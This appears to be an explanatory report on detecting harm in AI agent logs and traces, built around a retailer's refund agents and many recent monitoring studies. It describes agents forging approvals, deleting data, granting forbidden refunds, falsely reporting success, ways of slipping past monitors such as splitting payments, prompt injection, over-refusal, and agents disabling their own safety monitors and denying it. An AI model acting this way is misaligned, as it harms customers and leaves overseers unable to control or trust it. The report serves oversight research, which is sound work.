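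Developers can also slow the decline. Taylor and colleagues advise them to keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they remain an independent check. They also recommend keeping memory in text where possible and storing logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. They think developers could probably have prevented some past failures with existing techniques. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the recent trends will reverse on their own.

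These replies are most convincing for common faults, because a monitor has many chances to catch them and the company has many chances to improve it. They are weaker for a rare disaster, where one missed alert may be enough to let it happen. A retailer that rents its model cannot control how the vendor trains it, but it can test its monitor on a fixed set of known faults whenever the vendor changes the model. If the monitor catches fewer than before, it has become worse at finding those faults. The test cannot show whether the monitor would detect a kind of harm that nobody had thought to include.

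## Whether results reveal harm without the steps behind them

Checking records takes staff time, so a retailer has to decide whether its reviewers should start with results or traces. Starting with results works well if harmful runs end differently from harmless ones, but some harmful runs end the same way as harmless ones.

Suppose the refund team handled the cracked kettle twice. In one run, the policy agent reads the refund rules, a member of staff approves the £60, and the payment agent sends it. In the other, nobody is free to approve, so the payment agent copies a manager's name from an earlier case into the approval field and sends the £60. In both runs, the order is marked "approved, refunded" and the customer has the money. A reviewer who checked only the order system and the bank would pass both.

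Failed runs can also look alike in an outcome log. A customer asks for a refund on a blender while the payment service is down. One agent reports the problem and hands the case to staff. Another assumes the order is corrupt, deletes the customer's order history to start over, and gets the same error. If the log records only whether the refund went out, the two entries are identical. A trace with full content would contain the deletion, even if nobody had thought to check order histories.

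### Three threats to pass-or-fail scores

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general argument against judging agents by results alone in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They write about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare agents. Most benchmarks report only whether each attempt passed or failed, and people then draw conclusions that the score may not support.

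| Threat | Conclusion that may be wrong | Examples from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The score reflects the agent's ability | Agents copied answers from online write-ups; a scoring bug lowered one model's result by 16% |
| External validity | The ability will be useful in real work | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that passed a well-known test |
| Safety | A capable agent is safe to release | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

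Kirgis and colleagues found such examples by reading hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and leaderboards. They grouped the anomalies by theme, then compared the groups with reports from organisations that test advanced models, including METR, Apollo Research and AISI. Their collection shows that each problem occurs but not how often, because they were looking for kinds of failure and did not draw a random sample.

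### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues also analyzed in detail τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. It is the predecessor of a test that Advani used to study false claims of success. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks.

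Their main measure was pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts. It is stricter than an average success rate because it measures whether the agent is reliable. If an agent makes *n*ᵢ attempts at task *i* and succeeds in *c*ᵢ of them, the estimate over *T* tasks is

pass^5 = (1/*T*) × Σ C(*c*ᵢ, 5) / C(*n*ᵢ, 5),

where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *a*. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task scores 126/252 on it, or only 50%.

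The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never completed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest the task is at fault. The researchers used what they found to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labelling a log. Two language models applied the rubric after being given the policy and the expected answer, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

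They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Several of these had a cancellation as the expected answer when the policy did not allow one, so an agent that correctly refused was counted as failing. Another eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had database or grading errors.

When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score was 48% below the corrected one, so Kirgis and colleagues say the benchmark understated ability by nearly 50%. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

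Part of this rise came from the method itself, because removing tasks that almost every agent fails raises the average whatever the reason for the failures, so the manual checks are essential. They have some outside support, since an Amazon team that reviewed the same benchmark independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the first team had also flagged. But the two teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, which shows that people can dispute the right answer even in a simulation with a written policy.

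The logs also show a failure more relevant to harm, in which the agent gives a customer something the policy forbids. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for something forbidden. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The benchmark presumably scored most of these runs as failures, because the database ended in the wrong state. But the score could not distinguish giving money away from doing too little, and a retailer would much prefer the second kind of failure.

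### Correct results that break the rules

Many successful runs contain milder faults than the forged approval. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-Bench's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-5 review how the models completed the tasks they passed. GPT-5 checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of successful runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task.

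The checks also changed which model looked better. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When only runs that passed every check counted, Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had faulted and confirmed the faults in about 94% to 95% of them for each model.

These figures count broken rules, which are not always harms. In the airline cases, actions the policy forbade made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations, and most of the rest were false statements to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, but the most common violation in the wider set of runs was sending a message and a tool call together. That breaks the test's protocol but would harm nobody. If the retailer flagged every broken rule, reviewers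 would have to search many trivial alerts to find the forged approval.

### How an analyst turns a question into a count

An analyst therefore has to decide exactly what to look for. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Gather the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read a selection of them.
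4. Turn the purpose into a precise question about things that are visible in a log.
5. Build a scanner, an automatic method for finding a pattern, such as a keyword search or a language model with a rubric.
6. Check the scanner's labels against human ones.
7. Count the labels and use the results.

In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges that each agent attempted ten times. When the researchers read some low-scoring logs, they found agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently.

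To check whether refusals explained the failures, they therefore had a language model give each log one of four labels. "No refusal" meant the agent earnestly tried. "Partial refusal" meant it showed some reluctance but made real progress. "Indirect refusal" meant it avoided the task without saying so, and "critical refusal" meant it persistently refused and never tried. In small trial runs, the model sometimes started solving the challenge instead of labelling the log, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

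A researcher then labelled 400 samples by hand, and the model's labels were 99.0% accurate. While reviewing them, the researchers noticed agents that gave up after claiming the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal, reran the scanner, and counted refusals by model.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 99.0% figure. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the labelling model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. They also tested the revised scanner against the same human labels that had prompted the revision. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a scanner on logs that weren't used to write its rubric, because otherwise it can look better than it is.

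The retailer could use the same procedure to find out whether its agents ignore the refund rules. The visible sign would be a payment with no earlier lookup of the rules, or one that contradicts the rules the agent had read. After checking the labels by hand, including a sample of runs that the scanner passed, the analyst would compare them with the outcomes. An audit of 3,000 refunds might give these invented figures:

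| | Followed the rules | Ignored or broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 2,835 | 135 |
| Harmful result | 15 | 15 |

Harm followed in 10% of the runs that ignored or broke the rules (15 of 150) and in about 0.5% of the others (15 of 2,850), a risk ratio of about 19. The ratio does not prove that ignoring the rules caused the harm, because agents may ignore them mostly on confusing claims, which would often go wrong anyway.

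If the retailer looked only at results, it would find all 30 harmful refunds but miss the 135 refunds in which an agent ignored the rules without causing harm. Checking only whether agents followed the rules would miss half of the harmful refunds.

### Harm when every step looks normal

An agent that follows the rules can still do harm if the rules are wrong. Suppose the retailer's website promises refunds for 30 days, but someone typed 14 into the rules that the policy agent reads. The agent looks up the rules, applies them correctly, and refuses a refund to a customer who asks on day 20. A scanner would label every such run as following the rules. The retailer would learn of the mistake from complaints, or from a rise in refusals.

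Other harms appear only when someone compares many results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of synthetic loan applications with the same finances but different statements about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt in the other, though each explanation was plausible on its own.

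A bank could not observe such pairs in its live records, because each customer applies only once. If about half of applicants get a loan, the bank would need roughly 2,900 applications from each group to detect a gap of 3.7 percentage points. It would also have to rule out real differences in the groups' finances as the cause. Rerunning old applications with one detail changed would be easier and would still compare results.

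Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) documents a similar effect with real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents bargain for them in an office market. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

When Opus sold an item in one of these mixed markets and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in an experiment where the median item cost $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

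Someone who looked only at the $38 sale would probably see an ordinary negotiation that ended in agreement. They would have to compare it with the other sale to see the $27 gap. Nobody lost this money, because people exchanged goods only on the terms of an all-Opus market. A poor bargain is also a mild harm. But the experiment shows that the people affected may not notice a loss, so a company that relied on complaints would miss it too.

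Damage can also come from many choices that are each reasonable. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated agents that each had one job to finish on either of two servers. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. The researchers showed the agents correct evidence that A was working again. Nine jobs remained, and in the final round A could complete six and B two. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

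*C*(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

The agents could therefore have completed eight jobs. In all 24 Claude Haiku 5.5 trials where the instructions explained how A could recover, all nine agents chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. Each agent had acted on good evidence. In another test, the researchers gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With two other models, groups whose members had different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose members had the same number, although the agents' overall preference for each server barely changed. A monitor that checked each agent separately, or only counted how often agents picked each server, would have missed the problem.

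*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a more serious version in a simulated clinic with a full calendar. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and rebook it. When patients' details arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, one for each caller, managed this in 70.2% of cases, compared with 84.6% for a single agent that served everyone. In 57% of the cases where the teams failed, they had booked the urgent patient for a later day. Each of these bookings could look considerate, since it left other patients' appointments alone. Traces were still useful in a separate test with a shared computing budget, where they showed some models stopping other users' jobs without permission.

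### From benchmarks to live refunds

The percentages from τ-Bench will not carry over to a retailer. The models are several releases old, the customers follow scripts, and every task has an expected answer written in advance, which real refund requests do not have. Even pass^5 is hard to measure on live work because a customer normally makes a request once, so the retailer would have to replay old requests several times with a dummy payment service. Cao and colleagues point out that their policy checks need a written policy and cannot detect when an agent breaks an unwritten norm that experienced staff follow.

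Two runs can end in the same recorded state when only one of them was acceptable. A single example is enough to prove this, regardless of the models or the percentages. The faulty tasks also show that expected results can be wrong, so a retailer that writes its own should read the traces of some apparent failures before it blames the agent.

Kirgis and colleagues say that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave later, in reply to the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world. The reply is good for benchmarks but weaker for a live refund, where the customer's £60 is what matters. The retailer's main reason to read traces of successful refunds is that it will use the same agent again tomorrow. The retailer also doesn't always need precise rates. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed cases are enough when the danger is something like a deleted database. The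 analyst can then discard many false alarms by hand, provided the scanner misses as few real cases as possible.

### Which harms need which record

A monitor needs outcomes first to catch honest errors, such as the payment to the cancelled card. The trace becomes useful afterwards, when the retailer wants to know where the mistake began.

Detecting misuse mainly requires traces, because the person who knows about the harm gains from it and has little reason to report it. When a customer supports a claim with a photograph of somebody else's kettle, the evidence is in the photograph and the conversation. A reviewer may have to compare several claims to see that the same photograph appears twice.

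Monitoring for prompt injection requires both outcome logs and traces. If hidden instructions in a document make an agent send a refund to another account, the missing money reveals the harm, and the trace can identify the document. If the instructions instead make the agent send customers' addresses to an outsider, no order or balance changes, so the trace may be the retailer's only evidence until someone misuses the addresses.

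Traces and outcome logs are also both necessary when an agent pursues something its operator did not want. The agent that forged an approval still issued a correct refund, so the evidence was in the trace. But if an agent offered slightly too little on every partial refund, only a comparison of many results would reveal it.

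## How accurately monitors find harm in agent records

Anyone who opens the trace can see the forged approval, but the retailer handles 5,000 refunds a day and its staff can read only a few traces. A monitor has to select which ones. Its detection rate is the share of harmful runs that trigger an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that do. Its precision is the share of its alerts that come from harmful runs.

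### Four kinds of monitor

Fixed rules test conditions that software can check exactly. The retailer might flag every payment above £50 whose trace contains no approval. That rule would catch the £320 coffee machine but miss a £60 refund split into two £30 payments. It would also miss the forged approval unless it checked the staff system for the manager's decision.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, wrote such rules for tasks that ended in a stated total. One rule recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received, and another checked that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. In 120 new runs, the same rules caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 correct runs. This accuracy is possible when a task has one right total. Rules for more open-ended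 tasks can raise many false alarms, as *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) shows. One of its rules looked for unsupported numbers but also matched list numbering and parts of dates. Only 24% of its alerts were correct, whereas flagging answers at random would have been correct about 56% of the time, because 56% of the answers in the set were wrong.

Statistical change detectors learn what normal runs look like and raise an alert when a run departs from them, so nobody has to describe the harm in advance. Dubey's detector predicts each step of a run from the earlier ones and measures how far the prediction was off. It then adds up the surprises with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

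*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t* and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary variation. If every step has a surprise of 1 and the allowance is 0.5, the sum reaches 4 after eight steps, although no single step stands out. Dubey set the alarm level so that about 5% of a set of healthy runs would cross it.

A language model can also grade the trace, as the second model in AgentSight does. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a grader that must cite its evidence. One model searches the trace and the final state of the agent's environment, then proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check compares every claim with its source, and a verdict stands only if the confirmed claims support it. On 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks, Sauron using GPT-5.6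 Sol found 97% of the criteria that the agents had failed to meet, and 94% of the criteria it reported as unmet were unmet.

Weaker graders can be useless. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Graders that depend on an agent's written reasoning will also get worse if that reasoning becomes less informative.

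Human reviewers can use facts that are missing from the trace, but they are slow and often unsure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts took 84 hours to find the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes a run, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. Judging whether a refund was harmful should be quicker than finding the step where the agent went wrong, but it still takes a person minutes, while a rule runs in microseconds.

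### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

In general, if a share *π* of runs is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

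For half of its alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only 90 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. Catching all 100 harmful runs would raise precision only to 1.0% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

Precision falls as failures become rarer, so published figures can be misleading. Sauron's 94% precision was measured on a set in which about 30% of the criteria were unmet. Naagarajan and Streif report results at more realistic failure rates. With a 10% false-alarm rate, their detector had a precision of 25% when 5% of runs failed and 6% when 1% did. Those figures imply that it detected about 63% of failures. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would raise roughly 1,600 false alerts for each correct one.

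Low precision is more acceptable when the harm is serious. At 0.9% precision, staff would read about 112 alerts to find one harmful run, which would take about 50 hours at 27 minutes per alert. A retailer wouldn't spend that long to find a misdirected £60, but a hospital might to find an agent that had changed a prescription.

### What a second review stage changes

A company can have a monitor that uses little compute read every record, and a more careful one read only the records that the first flags. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes this for single actions, using rules to select which ones a language model inspects before the agent carries them out.

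The table shows the idea applied to the million runs, with Sauron as the second stage. In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of the faulty runs and flagged 2% of their clean counterparts. Grading cost about $3 for each of the 100 personal-assistant tasks.

| Arrangement | Runs graded by Sauron | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Sauron's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
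| Cheap monitor alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | None |
| Cheap monitor, then Sauron | 10,089 | 87 | 200 | 30% | About $30,000 |
| Sauron alone | 1,000,000 | 97 | 19,998 | 0.5% | About $3 million |

The second stage cuts the staff's reading from about 4,600 hours to about 130. But it misses three of the 90 harmful runs, and it cannot recover the ten that the first-stage monitor missed.

This calculation assumes that Sauron is as accurate on the flagged runs as on any others. But a harmless run that sets off one monitor is probably more likely to set off the next. If Sauron's false-alarm rate on such runs were 20% instead of 2%, about 2,000 false alerts would remain, precision would fall to 4%, and staff would need more than 900 hours.

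The quality of the second stage matters as much. Dubey simulated a detector that decides when to call a language model, first assuming that the model would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs. The combination kept 82% of the detections that calling the model at every step would have produced, using 8% of the calls. When Dubey measured a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. With those figures, the combination kept only 43% of the detections, though it still avoided most of the calls.

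A company can also rank its runs by score instead of using an alarm level, as Naagarajan and Streif advise. If staff can read 200 runs a week, they read the 200 with the highest scores. The workload stays fixed, but harmful runs that rank lower go unread.

### A detector that stopped working when the model changed

Dubey's August 2026 study is one of the largest tests of lightweight monitors on live agents. It covers 2,823 runs in three agent frameworks, with two Qwen models, a Llama model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, stating in one place that all of them did and in another that 770 did.

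In the basic version, the telemetry for each step is 43 numbers. Thirty-two represent the text the agent produced, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and the rest record the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and any error. The detector learns only from healthy runs, and scoring a step takes about a fifth of a millisecond.

Dubey then injected faults at known steps and counted how many the detector caught in nine sets of runs:

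| Injected fault | Share caught, lowest to highest set |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17% to 100% |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The detector also caught 66% to 86% of sudden changes of goal in four of the five sets that contained them. It did worst when the information was wrong but the agent behaved normally, as happened in the kettle refund failure. Adding measures of whether tool results fitted the agent's requests raised detection of the two content faults from 28% to 59%.

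For a company that rents its model, the most important result is that Dubey's detector worked poorly on a new model until it was recalibrated. Dubey calibrated the detector on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.527. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a random faulty run a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

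If the retailer's vendor replaces the model in June, the retailer has to collect runs from the new model, and someone has to decide which ones are healthy, before it can trust such a detector again. A few mistakes may not matter much, because a different detector that Naagarajan and Streif built remained useful when about 30% of its calibration runs were failures. A consistent fault is more dangerous, because if the new model had split refunds from its first day, the detector would learn to treat split refunds as normal.

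A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alerts. Dubey's detector had an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs collected by other researchers. But with an alarm threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would. Most of those failures ended within three steps of the first fault, before the surprises could add up, and some failures can take a single step, such as a payment agent sending money to the wrong card.

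Dubey injected faults that disrupted the agents' work, and the detector looked for signs of disruption. None of the faults was deliberate harm. An agent that splits a refund to avoid approval makes ordinary calls that all succeed, so it may show fewer signs of disruption than an honest agent with a broken tool. The detector also did worse on accidental failures that nobody had injected. In 30 runs with no injected faults, 11 failed, and the detector ranked the failures no better than chance. It caught one of three invented figures. A five-line rule that checked whether the agent had given a final answer caught all seven runs in which the agent had stopped without one.

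### Tests on harmful runs

Dubey also tried the detector on ATBench, a set of agent runs labeled safe or unsafe. It caught 31% of the unsafe runs. The labels apply to whole runs, so they don't show whether an alarm came before or after the unsafe action. The rate varied with the kind of harm: 51% where the agent used more privileges than it should have, 47% where it trusted unchecked tool results, and 4% where it gave inaccurate information. For the retailer, this means the detector would miss almost every false promise of a refund.

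Sauron's test with planted faults is the most encouraging result. Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair based on the same simulated task but only one containing a fault. The faults included fabricated claims and shortcuts that satisfied the wording of a task but not its purpose. Because the researchers planted the faults, they knew the right label for every run, and the clean versions showed that Sauron was reacting to the fault rather than the topic. But some faults came from templates, and a fault that researchers can describe in a template may be easier to recognise than one that develops during real work.

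Sauron also needs written criteria for what to look for, and its personal-assistant tasks had an average of 26 each. Classifiers that check content against a fixed list of harms have a similar limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the classifiers it tested had no category for an agent that follows a hidden instruction.

There is much less evidence from live deployments. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a company's health monitor that tracked six agent profiles for 15 days. The monitor combined 20 signals into a score from 0 to 100 and forecast its own score eight hours ahead, and 99.65% of the forecasts were within ten points. The study gives no detection rate for harm, because only two periods of degradation occurred and nobody labelled individual runs as harmful. Nobody appears to have published such a rate based on independently labelled harmful runs from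 a live service. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors of misbehaviour, concludes that they are still far less reliable than realistic deployment requires.

### Finding the responsible step

Once the retailer knows that a run failed, it wants to find out which agent made the mistake and when. Researchers test this separately from detection, using runs that people have already labeled as failures or checked for errors.

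MAST, a classification by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), experts helped develop its 14 failure types from 150 traces. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

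Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset tests whether monitors can find the decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *TRAIL* (2025) tests whether monitors can find every error in a trace, locate it and assign it to one of about 20 categories. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses much longer runs, and in some of its sources the typical root cause lies 186 steps before the end.

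| Benchmark | Cases | Early score | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642 traces | Model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time | 87.5% agreement on the main failure type, in a different study |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Right agent 53.5%, right step 14.2% | Right agent 69.6%, right step 46.7% |
| TRAIL | 148 traces, 841 errors | Right place and category: 18% on research tasks, 5% on coding | 20.7% on both kinds together |
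| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 failed runs | Right step about 1%, reading the whole trace at once | Right step 23.6% |

Both MAST scores come from *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). The recent Who&When and LongRCA scores come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), whose method follows handoffs between agents backward from the final result and shows the grading model only the connected steps in detail. The recent TRAIL score comes from Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), who found in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that models settle on a plausible cause too early. Telling a model to keep looking for unread evidence helped on long traces, but on short ones it often made the model abandon a correct answer.

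For Who&When, Luo and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each task, which a retailer investigating a live refund would not have. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues found the faulty step without the answer in 50.0% of runs by automatically designed agent teams and 32.8% of runs by a human-designed team. AgenTracer, an earlier specialist model, scored well below this, at 37.3% and 20.7%. AgenTracer's developers trained it on about 2,500 failed runs labeled with the faulty step, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

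Systems score much higher when they are trained on runs similar to those they are tested on. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on part of a newer set, Who&When Pro, and it found the right step in 91.4% of the rest. When they trained it on their own data and tested it on the original Who&When, it scored 45.4% and 33.3% on the two kinds of team. A company could probably get better results by labelling its own failures, which takes about half an hour per failure.

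The labels that mark the decisive step in a failure are also questionable. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in three of the five sets of runs, all from Llama models. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the labelling convention counts the point of giving up as the decisive step. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 11% contained a step that had made success impossible. On Who&When, such rules score at most 16%, and the best systems clearly beat them. But many failures have several causes, and *MAESTRO (2026)* found that language models given the same failure can disagree about its cause.

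At these levels of accuracy, the retailer can use attribution to decide which part of a trace staff should read first, but can't rely on it to decide automatically which agent to withdraw. Who&When and LongRCA contain only failures, so their scores don't measure how many harmful runs a monitor would detect.

### Estimating what monitors miss

The worked example assumed that exactly 100 runs were harmful, but in real use nobody knows the number. Staff can learn the monitor's precision by checking every alert, but to calculate its detection rate they also need to know how many harmful runs it missed.

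Random audits can estimate the share of harmful runs that a monitor detects. Suppose staff confirm 90 harmful runs among the alerts, then read a random 3,000 of the 989,911 runs that raised no alert and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the runs without alerts, or about 990, could still be harmful. The monitor's detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To lower the upper limit from 990 missed runs to 100, staff would have to read about 30,000 runs and find no harm. At 27 minutes per run, that would take more than 13,000 hours.

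Staff can use their time better by reading a larger share of the runs that almost raised an alert. They might read one in ten of the 10,000 runs just below the alarm level and one in 1,000 of the rest, about 2,000 in total. To estimate how many harmful runs the monitor missed, they then count each harmful run found in the first group as ten and each one found in the second as 1,000. This works well if most missed runs score just below the alarm level. If most missed runs look entirely normal, the estimate will jump by 1,000 whenever staff happen to find one.

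Testing the monitor with planted cases, as the retailer does with its reviewers, takes less work. If the retailer plants 100 harmful refunds and the monitor catches 90, its detection rate for refunds of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. If the retailer has also confirmed 90 real cases among the monitor's alerts, it can divide that number by 0.9 to estimate that there were 100 real cases and the monitor missed ten. But this assumes that real harm is as easy to detect as planted harm. If the monitor catches only 30% of real cases, there were 300 and it missed 210. Planting copies of past incidents, with the details varied, makes the assumption safer, but only for kinds of harm that have already occurred.

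Comparing two monitors needs no extra labels, but it can overstate how much they catch. One monitor may catch most of what the other catches and still miss many failures. In Dubey's results, two detectors both caught 372 of 1,002 injected faults, one alone caught 273, and the other alone caught 57. The usual formula for two independent searches multiplies the two totals, 645 and 429, and divides by the overlap of 372. It gives about 744 faults, which implies that together the detectors missed only 42. They missed 300, because when one detector missed a fault, the other often missed it too. Customers' complaints and a monitor's alerts could overlap in the same way, since both tend to pick up the failures that are easiest to notice.

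## Whether the records themselves can be trusted

If the retailer plants 100 harmful refunds and its monitor catches 90, that result is meaningful only if the traces accurately describe what the agents did. The scaffold may have failed to record a second payment, the payment agent may have written "approved by a manager" when no manager saw the case, or someone may have edited the entry a week later. A note in shared memory may have been false from the start, or agents may have distorted it by summarising it repeatedly.

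### Steps that never reach the trace

Ordinary traces record model calls and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that many failures happen between those calls, when the scaffold moves information from one place to another. For example, a customer might begin a long chat by asking the retailer not to use card 1182. When the chat outgrows the model's input, the scaffold replaces the early messages with a summary, and the summary omits the request. If the agent then charges that card, the trace shows a summary and a payment, with no error. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

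Undoing a step can also leave the record incomplete. When software returns an agent to an earlier state, data from the abandoned step may remain on the server that runs the model. In another experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the model's input. A retailer that rents its model usually can't see such data. Retries cause a simpler problem. If the payment agent crashes and restarts, it may use one manager's approval for two payments, and both will look approved unless the log shows how many times the agent has used each approval.

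Shah and Kathrotia have the scaffold write a record at every transfer. Each record includes the content that went in and came out, its source, and the approval in force. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half normal and half with injected faults such as a lost constraint or a reused approval.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs caught | False-alarm rate | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
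| Spans in the OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The ordinary spans produced many false alarms because they lacked lasting records of approvals, so legitimate actions looked unauthorised. The high scores in the last two rows should be read with some caution because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields that would reveal them. The test shows that these fields are enough to detect six kinds of fault, but it didn't measure how often such faults occur in real work. Even the full records miss anything an agent does through an unlogged channel.

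### What an agent reports about itself

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures. In later tests, agents recorded failed runs as successes.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken internal safety monitoring, and that one of them had then denied it. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company is still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. Clearer instructions might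 be enough for an overzealous model, but a model that tends to evade monitoring would probably find another justification.

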